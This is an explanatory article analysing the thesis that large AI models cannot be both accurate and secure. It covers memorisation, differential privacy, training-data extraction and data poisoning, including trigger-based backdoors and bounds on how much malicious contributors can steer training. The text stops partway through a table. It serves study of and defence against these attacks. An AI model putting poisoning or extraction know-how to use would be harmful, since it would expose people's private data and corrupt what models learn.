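# The impossible-security thesis about large AI models

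## What does the thesis claim, and who put it forward?

The impossible-security thesis holds that a large AI model cannot be both highly accurate and secure if its developers train it on huge amounts of varied text from unvetted contributors. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues put it forward in *SoK* in September 2022. Security here means that the model does not give away private information from its training data and that a minority of malicious contributors cannot steer what it learns. They argue that high accuracy requires very large models that memorise very large amounts of data, and that only ordinary internet users write that much. These users, they say, differ too much from one another for any training method to protect the honest ones or screen out the malicious ones. This last claim rests on lower bounds, which are proofs that no method can bring an error below a stated size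 in every case.

### Parameters, gradients and two kinds of attack

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The number of parameters, d, is called the model's dimension because each full set of parameter values is a point in a space with d directions. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. By early 2021 researchers had reported a model with 1.6 trillion.

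Training starts from parameters that predict badly and improves them in small steps. At each step, the training program compares the model's predictions with real text and computes a gradient. The gradient is a vector of d numbers, one for each parameter, that gives the direction in which to change the parameters so the model fits that text better. The program shifts all the parameters slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with more text.

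In a privacy attack, an outsider questions a trained model to recover information from its training data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers extracted personal information from language models, sometimes simply by asking for a named person's home address. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training data to change what the model learns. One variety plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Developers train models on public internet text, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that almost anyone can create such text. Fake accounts make it easy to create in bulk, and Facebook alone removed about 6 billion of them in 2019.

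### The data that large models need

The argument begins by comparing the number of words in different sources. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion. The world's roughly 100 million books, at 100,000 words each, contain 10¹³. A billion people who each type 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade, a hundred times as many as all the books. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also put this at a million times Wikipedia, but their own figures give about 250,000 times. Much of what people type is in private messages, so the total shows how much text developers might be tempted to use more than what any actual model was trained on. PaLM, a language model that Google described in 2022, gives better evidence of what models are trained on. Half of its training data was social media conversation and 27% was web pages, compared with 13% from books and 4% from Wikipedia.

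El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that there is too little trustworthy text for developers to train on it alone, and less than there appears to be, since many books contain propaganda or outdated medicine. The main claim of their paper, they say, is that developers must therefore accept lower accuracy in exchange for security. This is an empirical premise, so the argument would not apply to a developer who reached the same accuracy on vetted text, and that result would not contradict any theorem.

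A small model could make only limited use of all that text. Through 2022 language models kept getting more accurate as they grew, and in many learning tasks the best results came from models with enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, which amounts to memorising the data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add an estimate in the spirit of Alan Turing. A human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, so if 1% of them serve conversation, a machine would need 10¹³ parameters to converse as well as a person. The 1% is a guess, and nothing shows that a synapse is equivalent to a parameter, so the argument that models must be large has to rest on the observed gains from scale.

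High dimension also helps an attacker. In linear regression, one of the simplest models, each training example pulls the parameters along a single direction. If the model has more parameters than examples, the legitimate examples leave many directions untouched, and one planted example can determine the parameters along one of them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues offer this as an intuition about large networks, which are not linear.

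The argument depends most on heterogeneity, the degree to which the data of honest users differ from one another. If people are asked to complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is", some will write Roger Federer and others Novak Djokovic or Rafael Nadal. More data from each person would not remove the difference, because they disagree. People who label photographs mostly agree, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues think language is far more exposed than image recognition. Writing style alone often identifies an author, which is further evidence that people differ greatly.

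A language model can still be accurate when people disagree like this, because it assigns a probability to every possible next word and can give each of the three players a probability that matches how often people name them. But the disagreement makes the model harder to secure. When honest people already write very different things, a malicious text does not stand out, and a model that has learned who writes what has learned something private.

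The problem is worse because each person supplies very little data. Three hundred words a day for ten years is about a million words, a millionth of the dimension of a trillion-parameter model. Suppose a user's examples behave like random draws with a spread of σ in each direction. The average of a million draws then misses that user's own long-run average by about σ√(10¹²/10⁶), or 1,000σ. Language data is also heavy-tailed. Most phrases are rare, and the sizes of gradients in language training follow a power law, with a few values far larger than the rest. So even two people with identical habits would supply samples that look different. The 2022 paper lists this sparsity as a separate feature of the data, but the 2023 revision lists only the other three.

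### From training to averaging

To treat security mathematically, El-Mhamdi and colleagues replace the problem of training a model with a much simpler one called mean estimation. The task is to compute the average of many users' vectors under a privacy or security requirement.

Suppose there are N users, and let Lₙ(θ) measure how badly the parameters θ fit the data of user n. Training looks for the θ that makes the total loss small:

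Loss(θ) = Σ Lₙ(θ) + R(θ)

The term R discourages extreme parameter values. The gradient of the total is the average of one vector per user, (1/N) Σ xₙ, where xₙ = N∇Lₙ(θ) + ∇R(θ) and ∇ stands for "the gradient of". Each training step therefore uses this average, or an estimate of it from a random batch of text.

One dishonest user can shift an average a long way, and an average can also reveal what a user sent. Suppose three users send 1, 2 and 9, which average 4. If the third user sends 90 instead, the average jumps to 31. And an outsider who learns that the average is 4, and knows that the other two users sent 1 and 2, can work out the 9.

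In one textbook case, learning is the same as averaging. Let each user's loss be the squared distance between θ and a fixed vector, Lₙ(θ) = ‖θ − xₙ‖², and leave out R. The total loss is smallest when Σ(θ − xₙ) = 0, which is true exactly when θ is the average of the xₙ. A method that could learn securely from every possible collection of data would therefore also have to compute averages securely, so no such method can exist if secure averaging is impossible.

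An attacker on the internet, however, can only plant text, and cannot send the training program arbitrary gradients. In 2022, three of the same researchers and Oscar Villemaud proved a theorem that partly addresses this difference. It shows that, for linear and logistic regression in a setting where each user also has a personal version of the model, an attacker who can only plant data can do about as much harm as one who can send any gradients. The proof assumes, among other things, that the loss is convex (roughly, that it has a single valley), which is not true of neural networks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is restricted and treat the theorem as suggestive.

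The reduction is valid, but it proves less than the thesis requires. It shows that no method is secure on every learning problem, but it doesn't show that language, which is one such problem or family of problems, is among the hard ones. It is also a theorem that no lossless compression program can shorten every file, yet these programs shorten English very well because English text is a small and regular part of all possible files. Similarly, every method of mean estimation fails on some arrangement of users' vectors, but we would have to measure the gradients of real people's writing to find out whether they resemble that arrangement.

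El-Mhamdi and colleagues work out what would follow if users' vectors were normally distributed, rather than measuring them. A typical vector would then lie about σ√d from the centre, where σ is the spread along any one direction and d is the number of parameters. For a trillion parameters, that distance is a million times σ. In a footnote, they grant that specific models "may escape this impossibility result", for instance by learning nothing, but they see no clear reason why transformers, the networks behind today's language models, would be a drastic exception. This puts the burden of proof on sceptics, even though the theorems leave open whether transformers are an exception.

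Another gap is that the textbook case measures accuracy by closeness to the average, whereas a language model is accurate when it predicts words well. Very different settings of a trillion parameters can yield nearly the same predictions. An error in one averaging step may cancel out in later steps or may build up, and the reduction does not show which.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a case in which security is possible. If most users are honest, and each supplies plenty of data drawn independently from one common source, some training methods can resist poisoning. One of them can bring the gradient of the honest users' loss arbitrarily close to zero, even when that loss has many local minima. Privacy is also easier to protect, because removing one user matters little when all users are alike. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the assumption of a common source "dangerously unrealistic" for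 language and say it has drawn researchers' attention away from the risks of deployed systems. Heterogeneity comes in degrees, so the thesis depends on how much of it real training data contain. The paper gives reasons to expect a great deal but gives no figure for any working model.

### Two versions and a footnote

The first version is dated 30 September 2022 and has the full title *SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models*. "SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a label computer-security researchers give to surveys of a field, and a foundation model is a large model that others adapt to their own tasks. The seven authors were El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi of École Polytechnique near Paris; Sadegh Farhadkhani, Rachid Guerraoui, Nirupam Gupta, Rafael Pinot and John Stephan of EPFL in Lausanne; and Lê Nguyên Hoang of the Tournesol association. Hoang had also worked on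 AI security at EPFL and is Tournesol's co-founder and president, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*. Tournesol collects human judgments about which content algorithms should promote, and the paper recommends that kind of database. Hoang therefore has an interest in the recommendation, though this has no bearing on the proofs.

El-Mhamdi had a second employer that the paper's first page does not list. His Polytechnique Insights profile, *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*, lists him as both an assistant professor at École Polytechnique and a research scientist at Google. The authors write in a footnote that the paper had "long been stalled by Google's approval system" because of one author's double affiliation.

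The second version followed in May 2023 under the title *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, with Sébastien Rouault as an eighth author. Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, reported in a two-sentence note with the same title that the paper's writers had "apparently" had to tone down the first version while they worked for Google and had updated it once they left. *Google Bard is a glorious reinvention of black-hat SEO spam and keyword-stuffing*, a blog post, went further, claiming that Google had tried to censor the paper and that El-Mhamdi had left the company over it. The footnote supports a delay and a connection with Google through one author. The two texts fit the toning-down story poorly, because the first version called differential privacy, the leading mathematical definition of privacy, "flawed", where the second has "not sufficient", and the first also asked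 for the wider ban.

That ban was a moratorium on the large-scale "development, deployment and commercialization" of foundation models, and of any high-dimensional model trained mostly on varied, user-generated data. The 2023 text drops "development" and adds a demand that regulators presume large models violate laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation until an independent agency has certified them, as happens with aircraft and medicines. This would move the burden of proof from the public to the developer.

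The presumption depends little on the theorems, because a regulator can ask for evidence of safety without believing that safety is impossible. Certification only makes sense if some models can pass, perhaps smaller ones or ones trained on vetted text. The same 2023 text recommends work on certifying the people who supply data, which would also be pointless if nothing could help. The moratorium depends more on the thesis, because the case for a general halt weakens if developers can make particular large models secure enough.

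Both titles contain the word "impossible", but the wording inside is more careful. In the 2022 abstract, the evidence serves to "suggest incompatibility" between accuracy and security, high accuracy "seems to require" very large models, and the lower bounds form "a compelling case". In the 2023 version, the impossibility applies to models that are "arbitrarily accurate and secure", which leaves room for models that are fairly accurate and fairly secure. The conclusion of both versions is less cautious, describing large models as "bound to be dangerous".

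The thesis reached a wider public in a form that claimed more than the poisoning theorem proves. In *SoK*, a note of April 2023, Bjarnason praised the first version after "a quick read". In a longer essay, *The poisoning of ChatGPT*, Bjarnason wrote that El-Mhamdi had "posited" that filtering out attacks on training data is "mathematically impossible". *On the Poisoning of LLMs* (Schneier, 2023) reprinted the passage on 25 May for the readers of a well-known security blog. The blog post about Google Bard describes securing a language model's training data as "probably mathematically impossible". The theorem covers any procedure that uses only the users' vectors, including one that discards suspicious vectors. It does not cover a filter that uses the identity of a document's author, or an editor who reads the document, because both have information beyond the vectors.

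The main objections to the thesis come from research on its assumptions about whether accurate models must memorise personal data, whether real users' gradients are as scattered as the bounds require, and how much poisoned data it takes to attack a real model.

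## Must an accurate model expose the people in its training data?

A model exposes a person if an outsider can learn something from it that the outsider could not have learned had the developers left that person's data out. Differential privacy turns this idea into a test of the training method. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single privacy unit, such as all the data of one user. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set X of possible results,

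P[A(D) ∈ X] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ X] + δ

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. The formula limits how much one unit can change the odds of producing any one of them. With ε = 0.1, the unit can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, and with ε = 2, about 7.4 times. With ε = 14, the value that El-Mhamdi and colleagues give for Apple's iOS 10, the limit is about 1.2 million times, which gives almost no protection. δ is a small allowance for results that break the limit.

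### Why rare examples matter

A method with a small ε cannot depend much on any one example. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that for some kinds of data, the most accurate methods must depend heavily on individual examples. Photographs of birds, for instance, include a few common species and poses and a long tail of unusual ones, many of which appear only once in a dataset of n pictures. Some of these single pictures are outliers that will hardly ever come up again. Others belong to types that each make up about 1/n of all pictures, and together these types make up a large share. One picture isn't enough to distinguish an outlier from a rare type, so the training program has to memorise both or the model will do badly on the rare types.

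Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model gets it right when the example is in the training data but probably would not otherwise. The theorem puts a price on failing to memorise:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ · (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ depends only on n and on how common the different types are. In Feldman's numerical example there are 50,000 pictures and 50,000 types, and the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the pictures are then the only example of their type. A method that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best method, which is about 15%. Feldman also cites early private image classifiers, which read photographed house numbers with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same models without privacy.

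Memorising only a picture's label, such as "bird", exposes nobody, so Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, asked when a model has to keep whole examples, including irrelevant details. Suppose each record has 1,000 yes-or-no entries, and the members of a group agree on a few dozen of them and otherwise vary at random. A learning method that has only one record from the group can't determine which entries are shared, so it has to keep nearly all of them to recognise the next member. Brown and colleagues measure what the model keeps by I(X; M | P), the information that the model M gives about the dataset X to someone who already knows the source P of the data. For tasks of this kind, including a simplified form of next-word prediction, they proved that every near-optimal method keeps an amount of information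 proportional to the size of the entire dataset. The details it has to keep are those of unusual people in small groups, and these are also the most sensitive.

This supports the thesis, but only for cases that appear once or a few times. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu showed in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) that a model needs to memorise less as examples of the same group accumulate. In one problem the amount falls in proportion to their number, and in the problem from Brown and colleagues each further example cuts it to about a quarter. A model can therefore learn a fact that appears in many documents without storing any one of them.

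The proofs also treat the groups as unrelated, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, finds it unclear how far the results apply to typical datasets. The proofs further assume that nobody tells the training program which details are irrelevant. A developer who deletes home addresses before training supplies some of that knowledge, and loses little accuracy on any question the model ought to answer.

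Outsiders cannot necessarily extract the information in a model's parameters. Brown and colleagues used simple attacks to recover examples from small networks that they trained on artificial data, but left open whether this could be done with large models. Outsiders have since extracted training data from commercial models. Feldman and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders could extract at least 0.852% of the training data of the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, including personal addresses. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long, nearly word-for-word passages from several commercial models and, in a few cases, whole books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of those books were already known to be heavily memorised by another model, so these results are little evidence of how much a model keeps of an ordinary person's writing.

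### The price of a private average

To estimate what privacy costs, El-Mhamdi and colleagues return to mean estimation, now with N users whose vectors have a length of at most Δ. They adapt a lower bound from Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*. For any differentially private method, there is some collection of vectors for which

mean squared error ≥ c · s(ε, δ) · d · Δ² / (N² · (log 2d)⁴)

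where c is an unspecified positive constant and s grows as the privacy requirement becomes stricter. The dimension matters because each of the d coordinates of a published average carries a faint trace of every user, and an outsider can add the traces up. Extra users make each trace fainter.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow in proportion to √d, as the length of a typical d-dimensional vector does. If Δ² = d, and we leave out the logarithm, the bound becomes d²/N², which is small only if d is far below N. A model with trillions of parameters cannot meet that condition, because there are only about 8 billion people on Earth. They conclude that no such model can be both accurate and private.

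For a trillion parameters and a billion users, an example that comes from neither paper, d·Δ²/N² = 10¹² · 10¹² / 10¹⁸ = 10⁶. The bound is this large, up to constants, when the vectors are confined to a ball, as they are here. Kattis and Nikolov have a bound for that case without a logarithmic factor, and it covers errors up to a tenth of the ball's radius. The more general theorem, for vectors confined to any symmetric convex shape, includes a logarithmic factor of about 6 × 10⁵, which would cut the bound to between 1 and 2, before the unknown constant.

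An error of 10⁶ is small for vectors this long. Since Δ² is 10¹², the bound is only about 10⁻⁶ of Δ², or a distance of a thousandth of Δ. Kattis and Nikolov also prove that the simple method of adding normally distributed noise to the true average comes within a constant factor of the best possible error. At ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, its squared error in this example would be about 14 × 10⁻⁶ of Δ², a distance of roughly 0.4% of Δ. By that standard, a billion users are plenty for a trillion parameters, since N would only need to be well above √d, which is a million.

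A good reply on behalf of the thesis is that training needs the average, which is much shorter than the individual vectors when users differ greatly. If a billion vectors of length Δ pointed in unrelated directions, their average would have a length of about Δ/√N, or Δ/32,000. An error of Δ/1,000 would be some 30 times as long. In general, the ratio of the squared error to the squared length of such an average is (d·Δ²/N²) / (Δ²/N) = d/N, so the error is again smaller than the average only if d is below N, whatever the value of Δ.

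Unrelated vectors are an extreme case, though, because they leave the model nothing general to learn. If the users' vectors shared a common part equal to 1% of Δ, the same error would be a tenth of that common part, and training could make progress. So a trillion-parameter model needs between a million and a trillion users, depending on how much real users' gradients have in common. This overlap could be measured, but the theorem does not specify it.

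Unlike this example, real training takes thousands of averages, one after another, and each reveals a little more. Under the basic rule for combining private steps, their epsilons and deltas add up. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but each step still has to be much noisier than a single average would need to be.

### A model trained privately from the start

The usual private training method computes a gradient for each privacy unit, shortens every gradient that exceeds a fixed length, averages the results and adds random noise. The developer sets Δ directly by choosing that length, but shortening the gradients distorts the average somewhat. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest language model with published parameters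 to have been trained privately from the beginning.

Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model the opening of each and checked whether it continued with the original text or a close match. They detected no memorisation. Every ordinary model in Google's Gemma family showed some, but the rate fell from one generation to the next as Google changed its training methods. Differential privacy therefore isn't the only thing that reduces memorisation.

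On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.8. On SIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, VaultGemma scored 46.2 and Gemma 3 1B scored 49.3. This is roughly what Feldman's theory predicts, since obscure facts appear in few documents and the patterns of everyday life appear in very many. Privacy explains only part of the gap, because VaultGemma also used the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

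VaultGemma is consistent with the privacy bound. Its privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its 13 trillion training tokens make about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ sequences. N is therefore about 13 times d, which satisfies even the strict condition.

A guarantee for sequences is also weaker than one for people. Someone who has written a great deal online contributes many sequences, and copies of the same text count as separate units. Removing a secret that appears in five sequences means removing all five, and each removal can change the odds of a result by a factor of e². Simply multiplying these factors gives e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Google's sampling repeated most documents fewer than three times, but some up to seven. El-Mhamdi and colleagues had made the same objection to earlier private models with ε of 3 or more, where five repeats give a factor above 3 million. These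 factors are worst-case limits, and the memorisation test suggests the actual leak may be far smaller.

Larger private models would need far more data. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters with varying amounts of noise and fitted curves to the results. For moderate values of ε, between 1 and 10, the best private model was 10 to 50 times smaller than the best ordinary model for the same amount of computation. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, extra computation helped little beyond about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, at a model size of 114 million parameters. Reducing the error further required data from more people or weaker privacy.

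McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well could take data from a billion people, 10²³ operations and an ε of about 10. If the number of people had to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need data from a trillion people. This extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested, but the result is at the pessimistic end of the range from the averaging problem. If the trillion were sequences of VaultGemma's length instead of people, the model would need 10¹⁵ tokens, which is nearly 80 times VaultGemma's training data and about as much as a billion people type in a decade.

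No larger language model appears to have been trained privately from scratch since Google's VaultGemma. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the proof that differential privacy works at production scale.

### False statements from private models

A private model that has failed to learn a rare fact could in principle admit it. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found in September 2026 that such models tend to make something up. They gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles, had them write the articles, split the results into single claims and checked each claim against the real article. The percentage of claims that the real article supports is called the FactScore. These are the averages for models that differ in how their developers first trained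 them on general text:

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Random older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion parameters, private) | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

Both of the newer ordinary models, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, beat the private model, VaultGemma, on all three sets. Neither is a perfect comparison, because Gemma 3 has a more recent recipe and Gemma 2, which had the same mixture of training data as VaultGemma, has twice as many parameters. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which came out in 2019, before any of them existed.

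Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new material, had a smaller effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on a collection that included articles about AI products too recent to appear in its original training data. The FactScore on those articles was 37.7 without privacy protection, 33.8 at ε = 16 and 31.6 at ε = 8, compared with 32.9 before any fine-tuning. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant on these articles, though it was on the science articles. Five graduate students who rated a sample of claims also found more unsupported statements in the private model's output.

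The noise seems to do this by moving probability from the right word to many wrong ones. To test how much repetition overcomes it, Ramesh and colleagues invented facts and taught them to GPT-2 in 15 passes through the data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in all, and at ε = 13 or below it learned nothing even at that rate. These thresholds come from a small experiment and do not carry over directly to larger ones. VaultGemma answers some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2, and training with very large batches dilutes the noise. The overall pattern still agrees with the memorisation theorems. It also shows that the method disadvantages people who never asked for privacy, because it suppresses obscure public facts as much as secrets.

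### Partial remedies and other people's secrets

Developers can avoid most of this loss of accuracy by training a model in the ordinary way on public text and using differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on sensitive records. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the guarantee then covers only those records, not what the model memorised earlier. Sinha and colleagues agree, and warn that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security. The objection is right about models first trained on text from the open web, which contains plenty of personal information. It would be much weaker if the first stage used only text that was safe to repeat, but developers would then face the shortage of vetted text on which the thesis relies.

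Some developers rely on federated learning, in which people's phones or computers calculate gradients and send the developer those instead of the raw text. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the belief that this protects privacy an "extremely damaging misconception". Federated learning is meant to produce a model as good as one trained centrally, so if accuracy comes from memorising the data, the finished model will have memorised it too. Encrypting the gradients in transit doesn't change that, but adding differential privacy would, with the drawbacks already described.

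Even a strict privacy guarantee for each user doesn't fully protect them, because other people's data often contains their secrets. Parents write to each other about a child's illness, and a careless employee can leak an employer's plans. Police identified the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer in California, from DNA evidence even though they had no record of his own DNA. Deleting everything that the child, the employer or the murderer wrote would not remove this information. Private training can even make a model more likely to learn such secrets than harmless rare facts, since a rumour that a thousand people repeat is common enough for the model to learn.

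El-Mhamdi and colleagues want to treat privacy as a collective problem, and point to correlated differential privacy as a way to do so. This stronger guarantee accounts for how much one person's records reveal about another's, so the noise must also hide a person's traces in related data. When people's data are closely connected, this takes more noise, which reduces accuracy more than the theorem for separate users suggests.

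## Do the theorems show that large models cannot resist poisoning?

The theorems do not show that large language models cannot resist poisoning. They prove that malicious users can always shift an average by some minimum amount, which depends on the share of malicious users and on how much the honest ones differ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that N users each send the learner one vector of length at most Δ, and that f of them are malicious. The malicious users can send any vectors within that limit. The learner may know how many there are but not which ones, and has to estimate the average of the honest users' vectors. According to the theorem, no method can guarantee that

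squared error ≤ f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²)

for every set of vectors and every possible group of honest users.

### Two explanations for the same data

The proof works even if each user sends a single number. Let N = 1,000, f = 1 and Δ = 1, and suppose that 999 users send −1 and one sends +1. If the user who sent +1 is malicious, the honest average is −1. If one of the others is malicious instead, the honest users are 998 who sent −1 and one who sent +1, and their average is −997/999, or about −0.998.

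The two averages differ by 2/999, or about 0.002. The learner sees the same thousand numbers in both cases, so any answer is wrong by at least 1/999, or about 0.001, in one of them. The square of this error is twice the figure in the theorem, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a small change to their proof nearly doubles the bound.

Better statistics can't help, because the numbers contain no information about who is honest. The learner could discard the +1 as an outlier, but in the second case that would silence an honest person with an unusual view. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, point out that people may regard this as unethical on subjects such as content moderation, where there is no clear right answer. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant who may send anything.)

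For other numbers of attackers, the unavoidable error is f/(N − f) times Δ, where f of the N users are malicious. It is about 1% of Δ if 1% of users are malicious, and half of Δ if a third are. If half are malicious, it equals Δ, and the learner could do as well by ignoring the data and answering zero. Adding users doesn't reduce this error if the malicious share stays the same, whereas the privacy bound shrinks as N grows.

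### Where the number of parameters comes in

All the vectors in the proof lie on a single line, so the dimension d affects the result only through the assumption that Δ grows in proportion to √d. Under that assumption, a model with 10¹² parameters has a Δ of about 10⁶, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that one malicious user in 1,000 makes a squared error of about 10⁶ unavoidable. They call one in 1,000 an extremely optimistic figure, given the number of fake accounts online.

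A squared error of 10⁶ is a distance of 1,000, or 0.1% of Δ. The proportion is the same in the example with single numbers, so by this measure a trillion-parameter model is no more exposed than a one-parameter model. Plain averaging also comes close to the best possible result. If the learner enforces the length limit and averages everything, malicious users can move the average by at most 2fΔ/N, which is 0.2% of Δ here. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make neither comparison.

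As with privacy, the effect on training depends on how long the error is compared with the part that the honest vectors have in common. If that part is only 0.01% of Δ, the error is ten times as long, and the attackers largely control the step.

There is also a mismatch between the proof and the assumption about Δ. The length of a typical vector grows like √d when users differ about equally in every direction, but the proof puts all their differences in one direction. When the differences are spread out, a learner can do much better. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, use guarantees of the form

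squared error ≤ κ · λ

where λ is the variance of the honest vectors in the direction in which they vary most, and κ depends on the method. A method called SMEA achieves a κ of roughly f/N, up to a constant, as long as attackers stay clearly below half of all users. It looks at every possible group of N − f vectors and averages the group with the smallest λ.

Suppose there are a billion users, one in 1,000 of them malicious, and the honest vectors vary randomly with a variance of 1 in each of a trillion directions. λ is then about 1,000, because there are a thousand times as many directions as users. The guaranteed squared error is about 1, up to a constant, instead of 10⁶. The squared length of the honest average is about 1,000, so the attackers would barely affect the estimate of it. This example is not from any of the papers, and real gradients may vary much more in some directions than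 in others, which would let attackers cause a larger error.

No developer could run SMEA on a model of that size. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023), which introduced it, gives a worst case of d³ operations for every possible group of users, and d³ alone would be 10³⁶. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) describes a faster alternative, but the number of operations still grows as d³. A better algorithm could remove these computational limits, whereas the limit proposed in the thesis would hold for every algorithm.

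### Honest examples that cancel out

Lê-Nguyên Hoang, who co-authored the impossible-security thesis, later proved a result that depends directly on dimension. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies linear and logistic regression, two simple models that weight each feature of an example and predict from the weighted sum. The training data contain H honest examples and P poisoned ones. Without a defence, a single poisoned example can make training produce any model the attacker chooses.

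Hoang considered two standard defences, each of which replaces the average of the gradients with something harder to manipulate. The clipped mean shortens every gradient that exceeds a set length and then averages them. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Attackers in the minority can no longer push the combined gradient as far as they like, but they can still make any model they choose a stationary point (a point where the combined gradient is zero) if

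d ≥ 169H² / P²

This is because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In these two models, the gradient of an honest example points along that example's own features, so honest gradients mostly cancel. If each has length 1, their average has an expected length of at most 12/√d. Attackers can make all their gradients point the same way, so with a million parameters, 100 honest examples together pull about as hard as 1.2 poisoned ones. The attackers win once P is larger than about 12H/√d. Allowing for chance raises the 12 to 13, which gives the condition d > 169(H/P)².

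The threshold is about 1.7 million parameters with 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, and 169 million with 1,000. Hoang concludes that linear models with more than a few million parameters are highly insecure if developers train them on text from the web.

Training stops if it reaches a stationary point, but the theorem does not prove that it will reach one. With the clipped mean it probably would, because clipping the gradients of these two models amounts to minimising a slightly different convex loss, and every stationary point of a convex loss is a minimum. This argument does not apply to the geometric median.

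The theorem also assumes that honest feature vectors are isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. Language is far from isotropic, since common words and constructions appear in almost every document. Gradients that share a direction don't cancel. The theorem also requires that attackers can choose the features of their examples as well as the labels. Hoang estimates that attackers who can only change labels are weaker by a factor of √d.

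Finally, the proof requires H to be at least 6,272 · d · ln d, which is about 150 billion honest examples for a model with 1.7 million parameters. Hoang gives a variant for smaller datasets, in which attackers need about 728√(H ln d) poisoned examples.

In experiments, much smaller models and datasets were vulnerable too. Hoang generated 5,000 honest examples and trained regression models on only some of the features, using two other defences that work on each coordinate separately. As the number of features grew, the error first fell, because the model had more information, and then rose, because the attackers had more directions to exploit. With enough features, the trained model was worse than one that had learned nothing. With one of the defences, two poisoned gradients among 5,002 seriously damaged linear regression. The best number of features fell as the number of attackers rose.

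Hoang found the same U-shaped curve with MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, and with a similar collection of clothing pictures, even when at most 1% of each batch was poisoned. But these experiments sent malicious gradients straight to the training program. In linear and logistic regression with unrestricted features, an attacker can produce any gradient by choosing the right example. This isn't true of real images, so planted pictures might do less harm than the gradients did.

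Hoang's argument about neural networks is only informal. When a network chooses among k possible answers, the threshold might be about k · H²/P² parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens, with 1% of its data poisoned, that would be around a billion parameters. Hoang expects the real threshold to be higher, because gradients in neural networks are not isotropic and an attacker may be unable to find text that produces the desired gradient.

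Grouping the data by source might raise the threshold further. Hoang conjectures that the threshold would grow in proportion to the number of examples from each honest source, provided the sources agree with one another.

### How many attackers a method can tolerate

Some methods do keep the damage within a known limit, even when honest users differ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure heterogeneity with two numbers, G and B, chosen so that for every setting of the parameters

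average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean ≤ G² + B² · (length of the mean)²

Earlier theory assumed that B was zero, so that a fixed G bounded the disagreement between users' gradients. This assumption fails even in simple cases. If one user's gradient is θ and another's is always 0, the gap between them grows without limit as θ grows.

When B is zero, learning can succeed as long as fewer than half the users are malicious. Allouah and colleagues proved that in general the malicious share must be below 1/(2 + B²), which is a third when B = 1. Even below that share, no method can guarantee that the honest users' loss will be closer to its minimum than

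(G² / 8μ) · f / (N − (2 + B²)f)

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. The second factor changes as follows:

| Malicious share | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
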